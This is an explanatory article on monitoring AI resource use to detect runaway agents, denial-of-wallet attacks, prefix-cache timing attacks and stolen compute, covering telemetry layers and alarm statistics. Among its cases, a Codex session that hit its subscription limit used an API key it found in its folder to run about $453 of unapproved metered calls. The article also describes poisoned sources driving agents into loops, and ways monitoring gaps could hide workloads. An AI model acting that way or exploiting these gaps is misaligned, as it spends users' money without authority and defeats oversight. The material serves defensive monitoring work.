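# Monitoring the resource use of AI systems to detect runaway agents, timing attacks and exhaustion attempts

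## What resource monitoring watches for, and the basic terms

Resource monitoring of AI systems means recording how much computation, time, memory, electricity, money and network traffic an AI system uses, and searching that record for signs of trouble. Operators of ordinary servers have done this for decades. The job is more pressing and harder with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because every answer takes a noticeable amount of work on expensive chips, and nobody can tell from the question alone how much. A system's telemetry is the set of measurements it records about its own operation. An activity's footprint is the pattern it leaves in the telemetry, whether the activity is a program stuck in a loop or a thief running up someone else's bill.

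### From request to bill

The service splits the text of each request into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The input usually holds more than the user typed, such as the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation or attached documents.

The model then works in two stages, according to *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), a paper on protecting shared model servers against timing attacks. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first output token. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Prefill requires heavy computation, which grows with the length of the input. Because decode is sequential, a long answer occupies the server for a long time even when the question is short.

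For each token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. Servers store these in a *KV cache* so that each decode step has to process only the newest token instead of the whole text. This saves much computation, but the cache is large, and all the requests in progress must share the memory that holds it. Many services also keep the cache for later requests that begin with the same text, which is called prefix caching. The match must be exact from the first token onward, because the stored results for each token depend on everything before it. If a word near the beginning differs, the server has to recompute everything from that word on.

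A user who receives the answer as a stream can observe two delays. *Time to first token* (TTFT) is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer, and it mostly reflects queueing and prefill. *Inter-token latency* (ITL) is the gap between successive tokens, and it mostly reflects decode. For an answer of $N$ tokens the total delay is

$$\text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i .$$

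Suppose the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. A 500-token answer then takes about 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it decode. If the same answer takes 15 seconds, a longer TTFT suggests a queue, a longer input or text missing from the cache, while longer gaps between tokens suggest a crowded server. At the end, the service counts the input and output tokens, applies its prices and adds the total to the customer's bill.

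### Why requests that look alike cost different amounts

Most of the variation comes from the output, whose length nobody knows until the model stops. This is worst with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, that such models may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3. An attacker can provoke the same behaviour. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint whose work SC Media reported, describes how putting one short, harmless-looking sentence before an ordinary question can make a reasoning model use far more tokens than the question needs.

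The cache also makes resource use vary. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can differ because the opening text of the second is already stored. According to Yan and Zhang, this prefix caching often reduces latency by as much as 73%. Load matters too, since a request that waits behind others has a longer TTFT even if the request itself is no different. A given request therefore has a range of plausible measurements, and a measurement can be judged too high only against that range.

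### From one task to many calls

An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a company's database. When a user asks an agent for a report on a firm's competitors, for example, the model might first output a tool call for a search. The software around the model runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model, which produces the next tool call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something halts the loop. An agent can also start subagents, which each do part of the work in their own loops and return a result. Answering one question may therefore take dozens of metered model calls that the user doesn't see.

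These calls get more expensive as the task goes on, because each carries everything that came before. If every step adds $k$ tokens, the $n$th call has about $nk$ tokens of input, and $n$ calls together have about

$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For 100 steps this is $5{,}050k$, about fifty times the input of 100 unrelated requests of $k$ tokens each. Prefix caching removes much of the repeated prefill by reusing stored results for the conversation so far, but those results still take up memory and every new token must still attend to them.

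OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance for software, describes a session in which the cost of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. The figures come from its 2026 guidance, as quoted by SC Media. If the rise is steady, the session costs about $25 in total, though no single turn looks alarming. OWASP is concerned about limits that check each request separately, because every request can stay within budget while many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

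### Five kinds of trouble

Operators look for several quite different things in this record, and high consumption means something different for each.

| Kind of trouble | What happens | Is an attacker needed? | What high consumption is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agent | An agent keeps consuming resources without progress | No | The harm |
| Exhaustion attack | Someone makes a system spend far more than a request warrants | Yes | The harm, and the attacker's aim |
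| Timing attack | Someone infers private information from how long operations take | Yes | Often absent |
| Stolen access | Someone runs models on another party's credentials or exposed server | Yes | A symptom, though the victim also pays for it |
| Diverted hardware | Chips meant for one job run another | Usually, though the culprit may be an insider | A symptom, or absent if the chips would have been busy anyway |

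An agent can run away without an attacker's involvement. Zhang and colleagues mention that agents that operate a computer may start background processes with no clear condition for ending, which keep a server working longer than the task requires. An attacker can also cause an agent to run away. Singh simulated a research assistant whose source kept returning more "related topics" to follow up. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02. I don't think operators should read much into the 500-to-1 ratio.

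Singh chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call for the demonstration, and Forcepoint has not yet seen this scenario in real use. But in real systems too, an agent misled by a poisoned page can show the same pattern of resource use as an agent with a badly written stopping rule.

Exhaustion attacks come in two forms. The older one attacks availability by overloading a service until legitimate users cannot reach it. The other, denial of wallet, runs up the victim's bill. It works because cloud services charge by use and usually keep serving anyone who has a valid key. The attacker may use a stolen key, so denial of wallet can overlap with stolen access. But someone who steals access to use the models wants the output, and has good reason to keep the bill small enough to escape notice.

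Timing attacks fit the general picture least well. Providers serve many customers, or *tenants*, from the same machines, and the system responds faster when a shared cache already holds the opening of a request. A tenant can therefore send guesses and use the TTFT to learn whether another tenant's text begins the same way. Each guess is an ordinary request at an ordinary price. Yan and Zhang point out that each guess reveals at most a few bits, so the attacker has to try many different continuations of the same opening. That branching pattern is the sign of an attack, and an alarm on total spending could miss it completely.

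Attackers can also divert computing resources through software. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called LeechHijack, which inserts the attacker's own computation into an agent's reasoning loop. The agent still gives the expected answers, but the victim pays for the attacker's computation as well as their own.

### OWASP's "unbounded consumption"

Security practitioners group much of this under the term "unbounded consumption", which ranked last in the 2025 edition of the OWASP GenAI Security Project's list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The project's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as a condition in which an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (an inference is one run of the model), resulting in denial of service, financial loss, model theft or degraded service.

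The category only partly matches the five kinds of trouble above. It includes model extraction, where someone collects enough answers from a model to train a copy of it. The side channels it mentions expose a model's weights and architecture, not another tenant's text. All six of its example scenarios involve an attacker, so none covers an agent that runs away by accident. Monitoring for unusual consumption is one of the entry's fifteen countermeasures, along with rate limits, timeouts and caps on queued actions.

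The category moved up to sixth place in the 2026 edition, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) page dates to August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with the OWASP project, gives that ranking. Eric (2026), a practitioner who checked the project's PDF, gives the same order in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*. He reports that the new entry centers on "cost asymmetry", meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. He adds that OWASP now considers limits on the rate of requests insufficient, partly because tool protocols can turn one request into a cascade of further operations.

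Unbounded consumption's move from tenth to sixth reflects growing worry among people who work on these systems, not a measured increase in cases. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes made up 75% of each ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%, and that the votes pushed unbounded consumption up. The worry could still be well founded, because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and a company that receives an unexpectedly large bill has little reason to report it to any of them.

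A diagram in the new edition is arguably more useful than the ranking to someone designing a monitor. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it as arranging the risks in rings, with points of entry such as malicious instructions on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive autonomy in the middle, and three final impacts at the centre, including overconsumption of resources. On this view, a surge in spending is often the last step of a problem that began elsewhere, and stopping the surge may leave the point of entry open.

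### Three questions about an alarm

When a measurement looks wrong, an operator can ask whether it is unusual, what caused it, and whether anyone caused it on purpose. Each question needs different evidence, and operators can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The launch of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows that unusual load doesn't require an attacker. Zhang and colleagues report that huge traffic, together with an underestimate of how much computing the model's reasoning would need, saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. Any sensible detector would have correctly flagged this load as unusual, but the cause was the model's popularity and its long answers.

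It is also hard to tell the cause of excessive output from a token count. The same survey divides excessive output into *overthinking*, where the text stays on the task and would end normally but continues long after it is useful, and *unbounded drift*, where the model starts repeating itself or looping and no longer progresses toward a stopping point. Length alone does not separate the two, according to the survey. To find out what keeps the output going, an operator generally has to look at the text or the sequence of tool calls.

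Intent is even harder to infer from resource use. In Singh's simulation, the agent was following its instructions to investigate related items, and the malicious party was whoever had prepared the source. Singh also describes an organisational obstacle in a blog post quoted by SC Media: security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards, and finance departments rarely review prompts or the design of agents. As a result, the people who notice an unusual bill often cannot find out what caused it.

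Researchers often measure a detector's quality by its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. When attacks are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. For example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless requests. If there are also 100 attacks and it catches all of them, about 99% of its alarms are still false.

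## What each layer of an AI system records

A request leaves records at seven layers, from the chip that does the arithmetic to the invoice, and different parties usually hold them. A company that calls a hosted model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests, can read the records of its own agents, computers and spending. The provider keeps the records of the chips and model servers. A company that runs its own model servers can have records from all seven layers if recording is turned on.

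| Layer | What it records | Units | Typical interval | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Utilisation, memory, power, temperature | %, MiB, watts, °C | 1 to 30 seconds | Whoever runs the machine |
| Serving engine | Queue length, KV cache use, TTFT, inter-token latency | Requests, %, seconds | 1 to 5 seconds | Whoever runs the model server |
| Gateway | Requests, tokens and cost by key | Counts, currency | Every request | The gateway's operator; customers usually get totals for their own keys |
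| Agent trace | Steps, tool calls, parent and child tasks | Counts, tokens, seconds | Every step | The agent's developer |
| Host | Processes, files, processor time, memory | Counts, seconds, bytes | Every event, or every few seconds | The machine's administrator |
| Network egress (outgoing traffic) | Destinations, connections, data sent | Counts, bytes | Every connection, or totals for a minute or more | The network's administrator |
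| Billing | Charges by account, key and model | Currency | Hours to a day | The account's owner, often the finance department |

### The chip

Most large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Operators look first at "utilisation", which is easy to misread. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of a sample period during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. A tiny kernel that never stops therefore gives a reading of 100%. In *GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user found that the figure for various deep-learning workloads swung between about 0% and 100%, "almost like a binary".

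NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, has a better measure. A GPU contains many separate processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA's *Profiling* page defines SM activity as the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. With $N$ SMs, an interval of length $T$, and $t_j$ the time for which SM number $j$ was active,

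$$\text{SM activity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{t_j}{T}.$$

NVIDIA's A100 chip has 108 SMs. If one kernel keeps a single SM occupied for a full second, utilisation is 100% but SM activity is only 1/108, or about 0.9%. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for a research computing cluster, therefore uses SM activity as the main signal for what it calls "Real Utilization".

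SM activity can also be high when the chip is doing little calculation, because threads waiting for data from memory count as active. According to NVIDIA, a value of at least 0.8 is necessary for effective use of the chip but doesn't guarantee it. This matters for language models because the chip must reread the model's weights from memory at each decode step. Tensor activity, which tracks the circuits that multiply matrices, and memory activity, which in practice peaks at about 80%, help to distinguish waiting from calculating.

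No counter measures whether the work was useful. NVIDIA supplies a test program that generates artificial load, and in NVIDIA's documented example it keeps an A100's tensor activity at about 93% while producing no useful output. A model that repeats the same sentence for an hour could also produce normal readings.

The readings also lose detail within each sampling interval. An SM activity of 0.2 can mean that a fifth of the chip worked for the whole interval or that the whole chip worked for a fifth of it. DCGM samples these counters once a second by default and at most ten times a second. The usual tool for passing the readings to a monitoring database collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* page. At that rate, a ten-second power surge can fall between two readings.

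It's also hard to connect a reading to a person. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* page, from an open-source toolkit for setting up computing clusters, lists the labels common to all DCGM metrics. They identify the host machine and the GPU's number, identifier, model and bus address, but not the user, key or request. The exporter can add the name of the Kubernetes pod (the container group in which a program runs), but NVIDIA leaves this off by default. Operators can separate readings most cleanly by partitioning a GPU into as many as seven isolated instances, since DCGM can report on each one.

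Missing data also needs careful interpretation. NVIDIA's developer tools compete with DCGM for the same hardware counters, so engineers sometimes pause DCGM's collection. One command pauses it for every GPU that the monitoring process covers, and the readings stay blank until someone resumes collection. An hour of blank readings may come from routine debugging, but an insider could also pause collection to hide another workload.

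### The serving engine

The serving engine is the software that loads a model onto the GPUs and schedules requests. The *Production Metrics* page for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, lists the number of requests running and waiting, the fraction of the KV cache in use, prefix cache hits, time to first token, inter-token latency and the number of times the engine has interrupted a request. vLLM writes a short summary to its log every five seconds, and a monitoring database can poll the full set of metrics more often, for example every second.

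vLLM's metrics are mostly totals and distributions. In a sample from its *Metrics* page, 138 of 140 requests had a time to first token of 80 milliseconds or less, and the other two, which the sample doesn't identify, took between 80 and 100. vLLM labels every metric with the model's name, but the sample has no label for the customer or the API key. To follow one customer, an operator has to match these figures with the gateway's log.

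vLLM records a request's total latency only when the request finishes, so a long answer is missing from the latency distribution while it is still being generated. Until then, it appears only as one more running request and a rising count of output tokens. vLLM measures time to first token (TTFT) from when it begins to split the input into tokens. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises the names and meanings of telemetry fields, and its *Gen AI* page defines the equivalent measurement as starting when the client sends the request. If a user complains of a five-second wait and vLLM's TTFT is half a second, the delay was probably in the network or at the gateway.

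### Why batching blurs the cause

A serving engine batches requests, working on many at once. Each pass through the model typically produces one new token for every request in decode, and may also process the input of new requests. Batching uses the chip much more efficiently than handling requests one by one, but makes it hard to tell which request is responsible for heavy resource use.

Suppose eight users are receiving answers with 20 milliseconds between tokens. A ninth request arrives with a very long document, and the pass that processes it takes 200 milliseconds. vLLM gives every request in a pass the same timestamp, so all eight users' timings now include a 200-millisecond gap. The ninth request's inter-token latency doesn't, because its own wait for a first token counts as TTFT. Someone who searches for the cause among the requests with the worst inter-token latency will find the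 eight that suffered from it. (Many engines divide long inputs into pieces, which spreads the delay over several passes without changing who bears it.)

Memory pressure has a similar effect. When the KV cache is full, vLLM can put a running request back in the queue to make room for others. The interrupted request must repeat its prefill later, and if it had already begun to answer, the delay is included in its decode time. A harmless request can therefore look suspicious in the records because other requests filled the cache.

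The engine does have exact token counts for each request. But tokens are an imperfect guide to load, as a simple calculation shows. If request $i$ has $L_i(t)$ tokens in the cache at time $t$, the memory it occupies over its life is proportional to

$$M_i = \int L_i(t)\,dt .$$

Suppose two requests each produce 500 tokens over 10 seconds, one from a 500-token input and the other from a 20,000-token input. The short one holds about 750 tokens in cache on average, or 7,500 token-seconds. The long one uses about 202,500 token-seconds, 27 times as much, but a count of output tokens would show no difference between them. Power and SM activity are even harder to divide between requests, because the whole batch shares them. An operator can split them in proportion to tokens and get a usable estimate for cost accounting, but I wouldn't accuse a tenant based on that estimate.

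### The gateway and hidden reasoning

A gateway sits in front of the models, checks each caller's key, forwards the request and counts the resources each request uses. It is normally the first layer above the chip to record which customer caused a load.

Recorded token counts depend on what the provider returns. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for input tokens, output tokens, input tokens read from a cache and output tokens spent on reasoning. The input total should include the cached tokens and the output total should include the reasoning tokens, so adding all four fields counts some tokens twice. The reasoning field exists because many providers don't show customers the model's full intermediate reasoning. In OpenTelemetry's example, a call has 180 output tokens, 50 of them for reasoning. A customer who estimated usage from the 130 visible tokens would miss 28% of the output.

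Attackers can exploit this gap. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on models that accept images, in which the model generates invisible tokens that conceal a large amount of computation. The answer looks normal in length, so an operator has to compare the metered token count with the visible text to notice the attack.

The token count may also be missing, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* only recommends it, while requiring the operation name and provider. Old and new field names coexist because the project tells existing software not to switch to the new conventions by default. A dashboard that adds up only the new field can therefore leave out applications that still use the old one. The standard is also unfinished. Wang (2026), writing for the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, notes that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository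 in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

The gateway has a more basic blind spot as well, since it has no record of a call that goes around it.

### Agent traces

A trace is a set of linked records, called spans, each covering one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent. Other spans cover model calls and tool calls. With a complete trace, a developer can follow a task from the user's question through every search and subagent and add up the tokens used on each branch.

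Repetition is easiest to recognise at this layer. In infrastructure measurements, a server handling a thousand sensible requests can look the same as one handling an agent's thousandth identical search. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that ordinary infrastructure monitoring misses the failures that cost agents' owners the most: reasoning loops, bursts of tool calls and growing memory. It recommends recording tokens and tool calls per session.

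Many traces are incomplete. OpenTelemetry requires an agent's name and a conversation's identifier only when they are available. It makes message text optional because the text is likely to contain private information, but without it, it may be impossible to see why an agent kept going. Links between parent and child agents can also be hard to recover. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an issue in the open-source web publishing project Drupal, reports that all the information needed to reconstruct a conversation was present, but software could extract it only by searching for prefixes in a free-form list of tags.

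Busy systems often keep only a sample of traces, which creates a further gap. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span begins so that a sampler can decide whether to keep it: the operation, the provider, the model and the server's address and port. Token counts aren't known yet, so a sampler that runs at this point can't favour the calls that turn out to use many tokens.

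### The host and the network

The host is the computer that runs the agent or the model server. Its operating system can record each process that starts, which process started it, which files it opened, and how much memory and processor time it used. These records cover activity that never passes through the agent's own software, such as a background job left running after the task has ended. However, they give little indication of whether a program is doing the assigned work, because coding agents routinely start Python programs. If the model runs at a provider, the host's processor may be nearly idle even while the agent uses the model heavily.

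vLLM normally publishes host data about its own process (memory, processor time and number of open files), but not when the operator runs several API server processes.

Network logs add the destination of each connection. Encryption hides the prompts and answers, but a connection to a model provider's address is still visible, which is informative if the program has no reason to call a model. Traffic volume is a weaker signal because an agent can spend a lot of money while transferring little data. English text takes about four bytes per token, so a million tokens come to roughly 4 megabytes, less than many single photographs.

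### Billing

Unlike the agent's own log, the bill covers every metered call on an account, whichever program made it. AWS recommends it as a fallback for detecting gradual rises that operational metrics don't reveal.

Billing data is delayed and coarse. If an agent spends $r$ dollars an hour and charges take $d$ hours to appear, it will have spent about $rd$ dollars before anyone could notice from the bill. At $20 an hour and a 12-hour delay, that is $240. A daily total can also hide an hour of very heavy spending, because the day as a whole may look only moderately expensive. Charges are listed by account or key, seldom by the task that caused them, so if several programs share a key, their spending is combined into one number.

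### A $453 day

In July 2026 a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran into several of these gaps at once. The only account is the user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. The user had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a subscription, and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. When one session reached its subscription limit, it wrote scripts that called OpenAI's metered API directly, using a key from a configuration file in its working folder.

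The exported usage data recorded 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens under one key in a single day, and the billing page showed a cost of about $453. That averages roughly 32,400 tokens and 24 cents a request. A call of that size would not be unusual for work with images, so only the total revealed that the session was abnormal. The true cost was higher because the scripts also used a key for Google's Gemini models, but the user could not separate the scripts' usage of that key from their live application's.

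According to the post, Codex's own request log contained subscription traffic and no metered calls. It is plausible that Codex had only launched a script, and a separate Python process made the calls. OpenAI's support staff, as the user quotes them, confirmed that the company bills such traffic as API usage. But the user later wrote that the request log for the period of the incident "had rotated out" before they thought to save it. If this was the same log, the lack of metered calls in what remained proves little.

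Other layers did hold traces. The session's transcript included the scripts the agent wrote, and a status line showed a check that the address of OpenAI's API was reachable. Host records could have linked the Python processes to Codex, and network records could have shown their connections to both providers. The user mentions neither kind of record and found the spending on the billing page. The user had not turned on request logging for the API project, and it doesn't apply retroactively, so there were no request identifiers to give to support. The date also caused confusion because the billing data used universal time, which put a batch the user remembered from the morning of July 20 under July 19.

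The user had also set a $600 spending limit, but the month's total was $812.47. The session was making progress on its task, so it wasn't strictly a runaway agent, but it was spending money that nobody had meant to make available. A detector that looked only for loops would probably have missed it.

### Where trouble first appears

The table below matches the layers to the five kinds of trouble. The matches are judgements based on what each layer records, and they assume that every layer is switched on and that someone reads its records. "First" marks where an early sign is most likely to appear.

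| Layer | Runaway agent | Exhaustion attack | Timing attack | Stolen access | Diverted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Busy chip, with no cause visible | Busy chip or full memory | Nothing distinctive | Extra load, if the victim owns the server | Activity that the serving engine's load doesn't explain; the first sign if the culprit controls the host |
| Serving engine | Steady extra load | First: very long answers, a full cache or a growing queue | Many partial matches in the prefix cache, with no tenant's name | Extra load on an exposed server | Less work done than the chip's activity suggests |
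| Gateway | Many calls from one key | Unusual tokens per request, with the key responsible | First: one key sending many variants of the same opening | First: a known key with a new pattern of use | Usually nothing |
| Agent trace | First: repeated steps or spreading subagents | Long reasoning or tool chains after a particular input | Usually nothing | Nothing, if the thief calls the model directly | Extra steps, if the attacker has hijacked the agent's loop |
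| Host | Processes that outlive the task | High memory or processor use on a model server | Nothing distinctive | Unfamiliar logins or processes on an exposed server | First: an unfamiliar program using the GPU |
| Network egress | Repeated calls to the same tools or providers | Little beyond the volume of answers | Ordinary-looking requests | Nothing on the victim's network if the thief uses a stolen key elsewhere | Connections to unfamiliar destinations |
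| Billing | A late rise in cost | A late rise, which is the aim in denial of wallet | Little or nothing | A late rise, often the first sign for a victim who doesn't check usage by key | Little, if the chips would have been busy anyway |

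## How normal use is modelled and alarms are set

Before monitoring can trigger an alarm, someone has to decide how much resource use is too much. The simplest way is to set a fixed limit. More complex methods estimate a *baseline*, a model of normal use, and measure how much each new reading differs from it.

### Fixed thresholds and z-scores

A fixed threshold raises an alarm when a reading passes a set value, such as 200 tool calls in a session. It needs no history, so it works from the first day, and anyone can see why the alarm fired. AWS suggests starting values that are multiples of past use: five times the average number of tokens per session, three times the usual rate of tool calls, and a doubling of stored memory within an hour.

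Setting an alarm at a multiple of average use works badly when the average mixes different jobs. Suppose 90% of sessions are short questions that use 10,000 tokens each, and 10% are coding jobs that use 300,000 each. The average is 39,000 tokens, so an alarm set at five times the average would trigger at 195,000. Every coding job would trigger it, while a short question could use 19 times its normal amount without doing so.

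A z-score takes account of how much past readings varied as well as their average. For a reading $x$, with past mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The common three-sigma rule raises an alarm when $z$ is above 3 or below −3. If readings follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once in 370 readings.

However, extreme values inflate the standard deviation, which lowers their own z-scores and can keep them from being detected. Suppose ten sessions used 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 200 thousand tokens. The mean is 29, the standard deviation is about 60, and the last session's z-score is only 2.85. Even a far larger value would score no higher than 2.85, because the largest possible z-score in a batch of $n$ readings is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$.

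The robust version replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their own median:

$$z_{\text{robust}} = \frac{x-\text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 10,000 tokens and the MAD is 1,000, so the 200,000-token session scores 128. This method fails when more than half the readings are identical, because the MAD is then zero. A fixed threshold therefore works better for counts that are zero in most sessions, such as the number of subagents started.

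### Small rises that last

The three-sigma rule tests each reading separately, so it is slow to detect a small, persistent rise, such as an agent using slightly more tokens per step after a bad update. Two methods from factory quality control instead combine evidence from readings over time.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the newest reading a weight $\lambda$ and shrinks the weight of older ones at every step:

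$$m_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)m_{t-1}.$$

Averaging smooths out random variation, so the alarm limits can be much narrower. The limits settle at $\mu \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$ after the first few readings. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, which puts them just under one standard deviation from the mean.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

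$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h.$$

Here $z_t$ is the z-score of the current reading, $k$ is an allowance subtracted at each step, and $h$ is the alarm level. In normal conditions the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. When the average z-score stays above $k$, the sum climbs. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the rise the operator wants to detect. For a given rate of false alarms, this detects a rise of that size with the shortest average delay.

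The textbook chapter works through an example of 15 readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth reading on. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the sum changes as follows.

| Reading | Value | $z_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.491 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 8 (rise begins) | 59.762 | 1.952 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 59.462 | 1.892 | 2.985 |
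| 10 | 59.302 | 1.860 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 55.679 | 1.136 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 57.155 | 1.431 | 5.913 (alarm) |

The EWMA raises an alarm on the third reading after the rise, and CUSUM raises one on the fifth. The three-sigma rule never raises one, because the largest z-score in the series is 2.1, which occurs before the rise.

One series could be a fluke, so statisticians compare methods by *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm. The chapter gives these figures:

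| Lasting change in the mean | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$) | EWMA ($\lambda=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
| 0.5σ | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1σ | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

With a reading every five minutes, CUSUM takes about 52 minutes on average to detect a one-sigma rise, while the three-sigma rule takes about 3 hours 40 minutes. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for very large jumps, so operators often run both.

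The CUSUM in this table detects falls as well as rises. An operator worried only about overuse can drop the part that detects falls. *XCHART Statement*, a page of documentation for the SAS statistics software, tabulates run lengths for this one-sided version. With $h = 5$, a false alarm occurs every 931 readings on average, or about every three days. Raising $h$ to 6 extends that to about nine days and delays the detection of a one-sigma rise by only ten minutes.

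Those figures assume that readings are normally distributed and independent. On a busy server, one high reading tends to follow another, so CUSUM will add up a harmless busy spell as if it were a lasting change. Operators should therefore choose $h$ by replaying their own past data and counting the alarms.

### Daily cycles and rare extremes

A seasonal forecast compares each reading with what is normal for that hour and day. The simplest forecast is the reading from the same time last week. With five-minute readings that is 2,016 readings ago, so the operator monitors the difference

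$$e_t = x_t - x_{t-2016}$$

and applies a z-score or CUSUM to $e_t$ instead of $x_t$.

How well past traffic predicts future traffic depends on who or what sends the requests. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10.31 million requests over 213 days from an organisation that gave more than 3,000 users access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Chat traffic peaked in working hours and fell at night and at weekends. API requests had no such rhythm and arrived in irregular, dense bursts, which suggests that programs sent many of them. Last week's figures would therefore predict the chat traffic fairly well but the API traffic poorly.

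Larger traces also differ in whether they show a daily cycle. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found afternoon peaks and early-morning lows in 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for models. They attribute this to customers being spread around the world.

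Extreme-value methods deal with a different problem, which is how to set a limit that only one normal session in ten thousand should exceed. The operator chooses a high level $u$ and studies only the sessions above it. For many kinds of data, the amount $y$ by which these sessions exceed $u$ roughly follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

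The scale $\beta$ describes the typical size of the excess, and $\xi$ describes how heavy the tail is. If $N_u$ of $n$ past sessions exceeded $u$, the limit that a fraction $q$ of normal sessions will exceed is

$$T = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right].$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions used more than 200,000 tokens, with $\beta$ = 50,000 and $\xi = 0.5$. The one-in-ten-thousand limit is then 1.1 million tokens. With a light, exponential tail and the same $\beta$, it would be only 430,000. The operator can choose the false alarm rate directly, but with a heavy tail, a low rate means a session could waste a million tokens without raising an alarm.

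### Several metrics at once

Some problems show up only when measurements are viewed together. A busy GPU is normal, and so is an empty request queue, but a GPU that stays busy while nobody is sending requests is worth investigating.

An *isolation forest* is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a metric and a random cut-off and separates the readings above it from those below. An unusual reading tends to end up alone after few cuts. If isolating reading $x$ takes $\bar{\ell}(x)$ cuts on average, and $c(n)$ is the average expected for $n$ readings, the score is

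$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{\ell}(x)/c(n)}.$$

For trees built from 256 readings, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A reading that takes four cuts to isolate scores 0.76, and one that takes ten scores about 0.5, an ordinary score.

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses a set of readings $x$ into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings as $\hat{x}$. Its score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. An autoencoder trained on normal use learns that GPU activity rises with the number of requests, so its error is high for the busy GPU with the empty queue. Both methods save the operator from writing a rule for every suspicious combination, but their alarms are harder to explain than "this session made 200 tool calls". Listing the autoencoder's error for each metric separately helps explain its alarms.

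### Why AI workloads are hard to model

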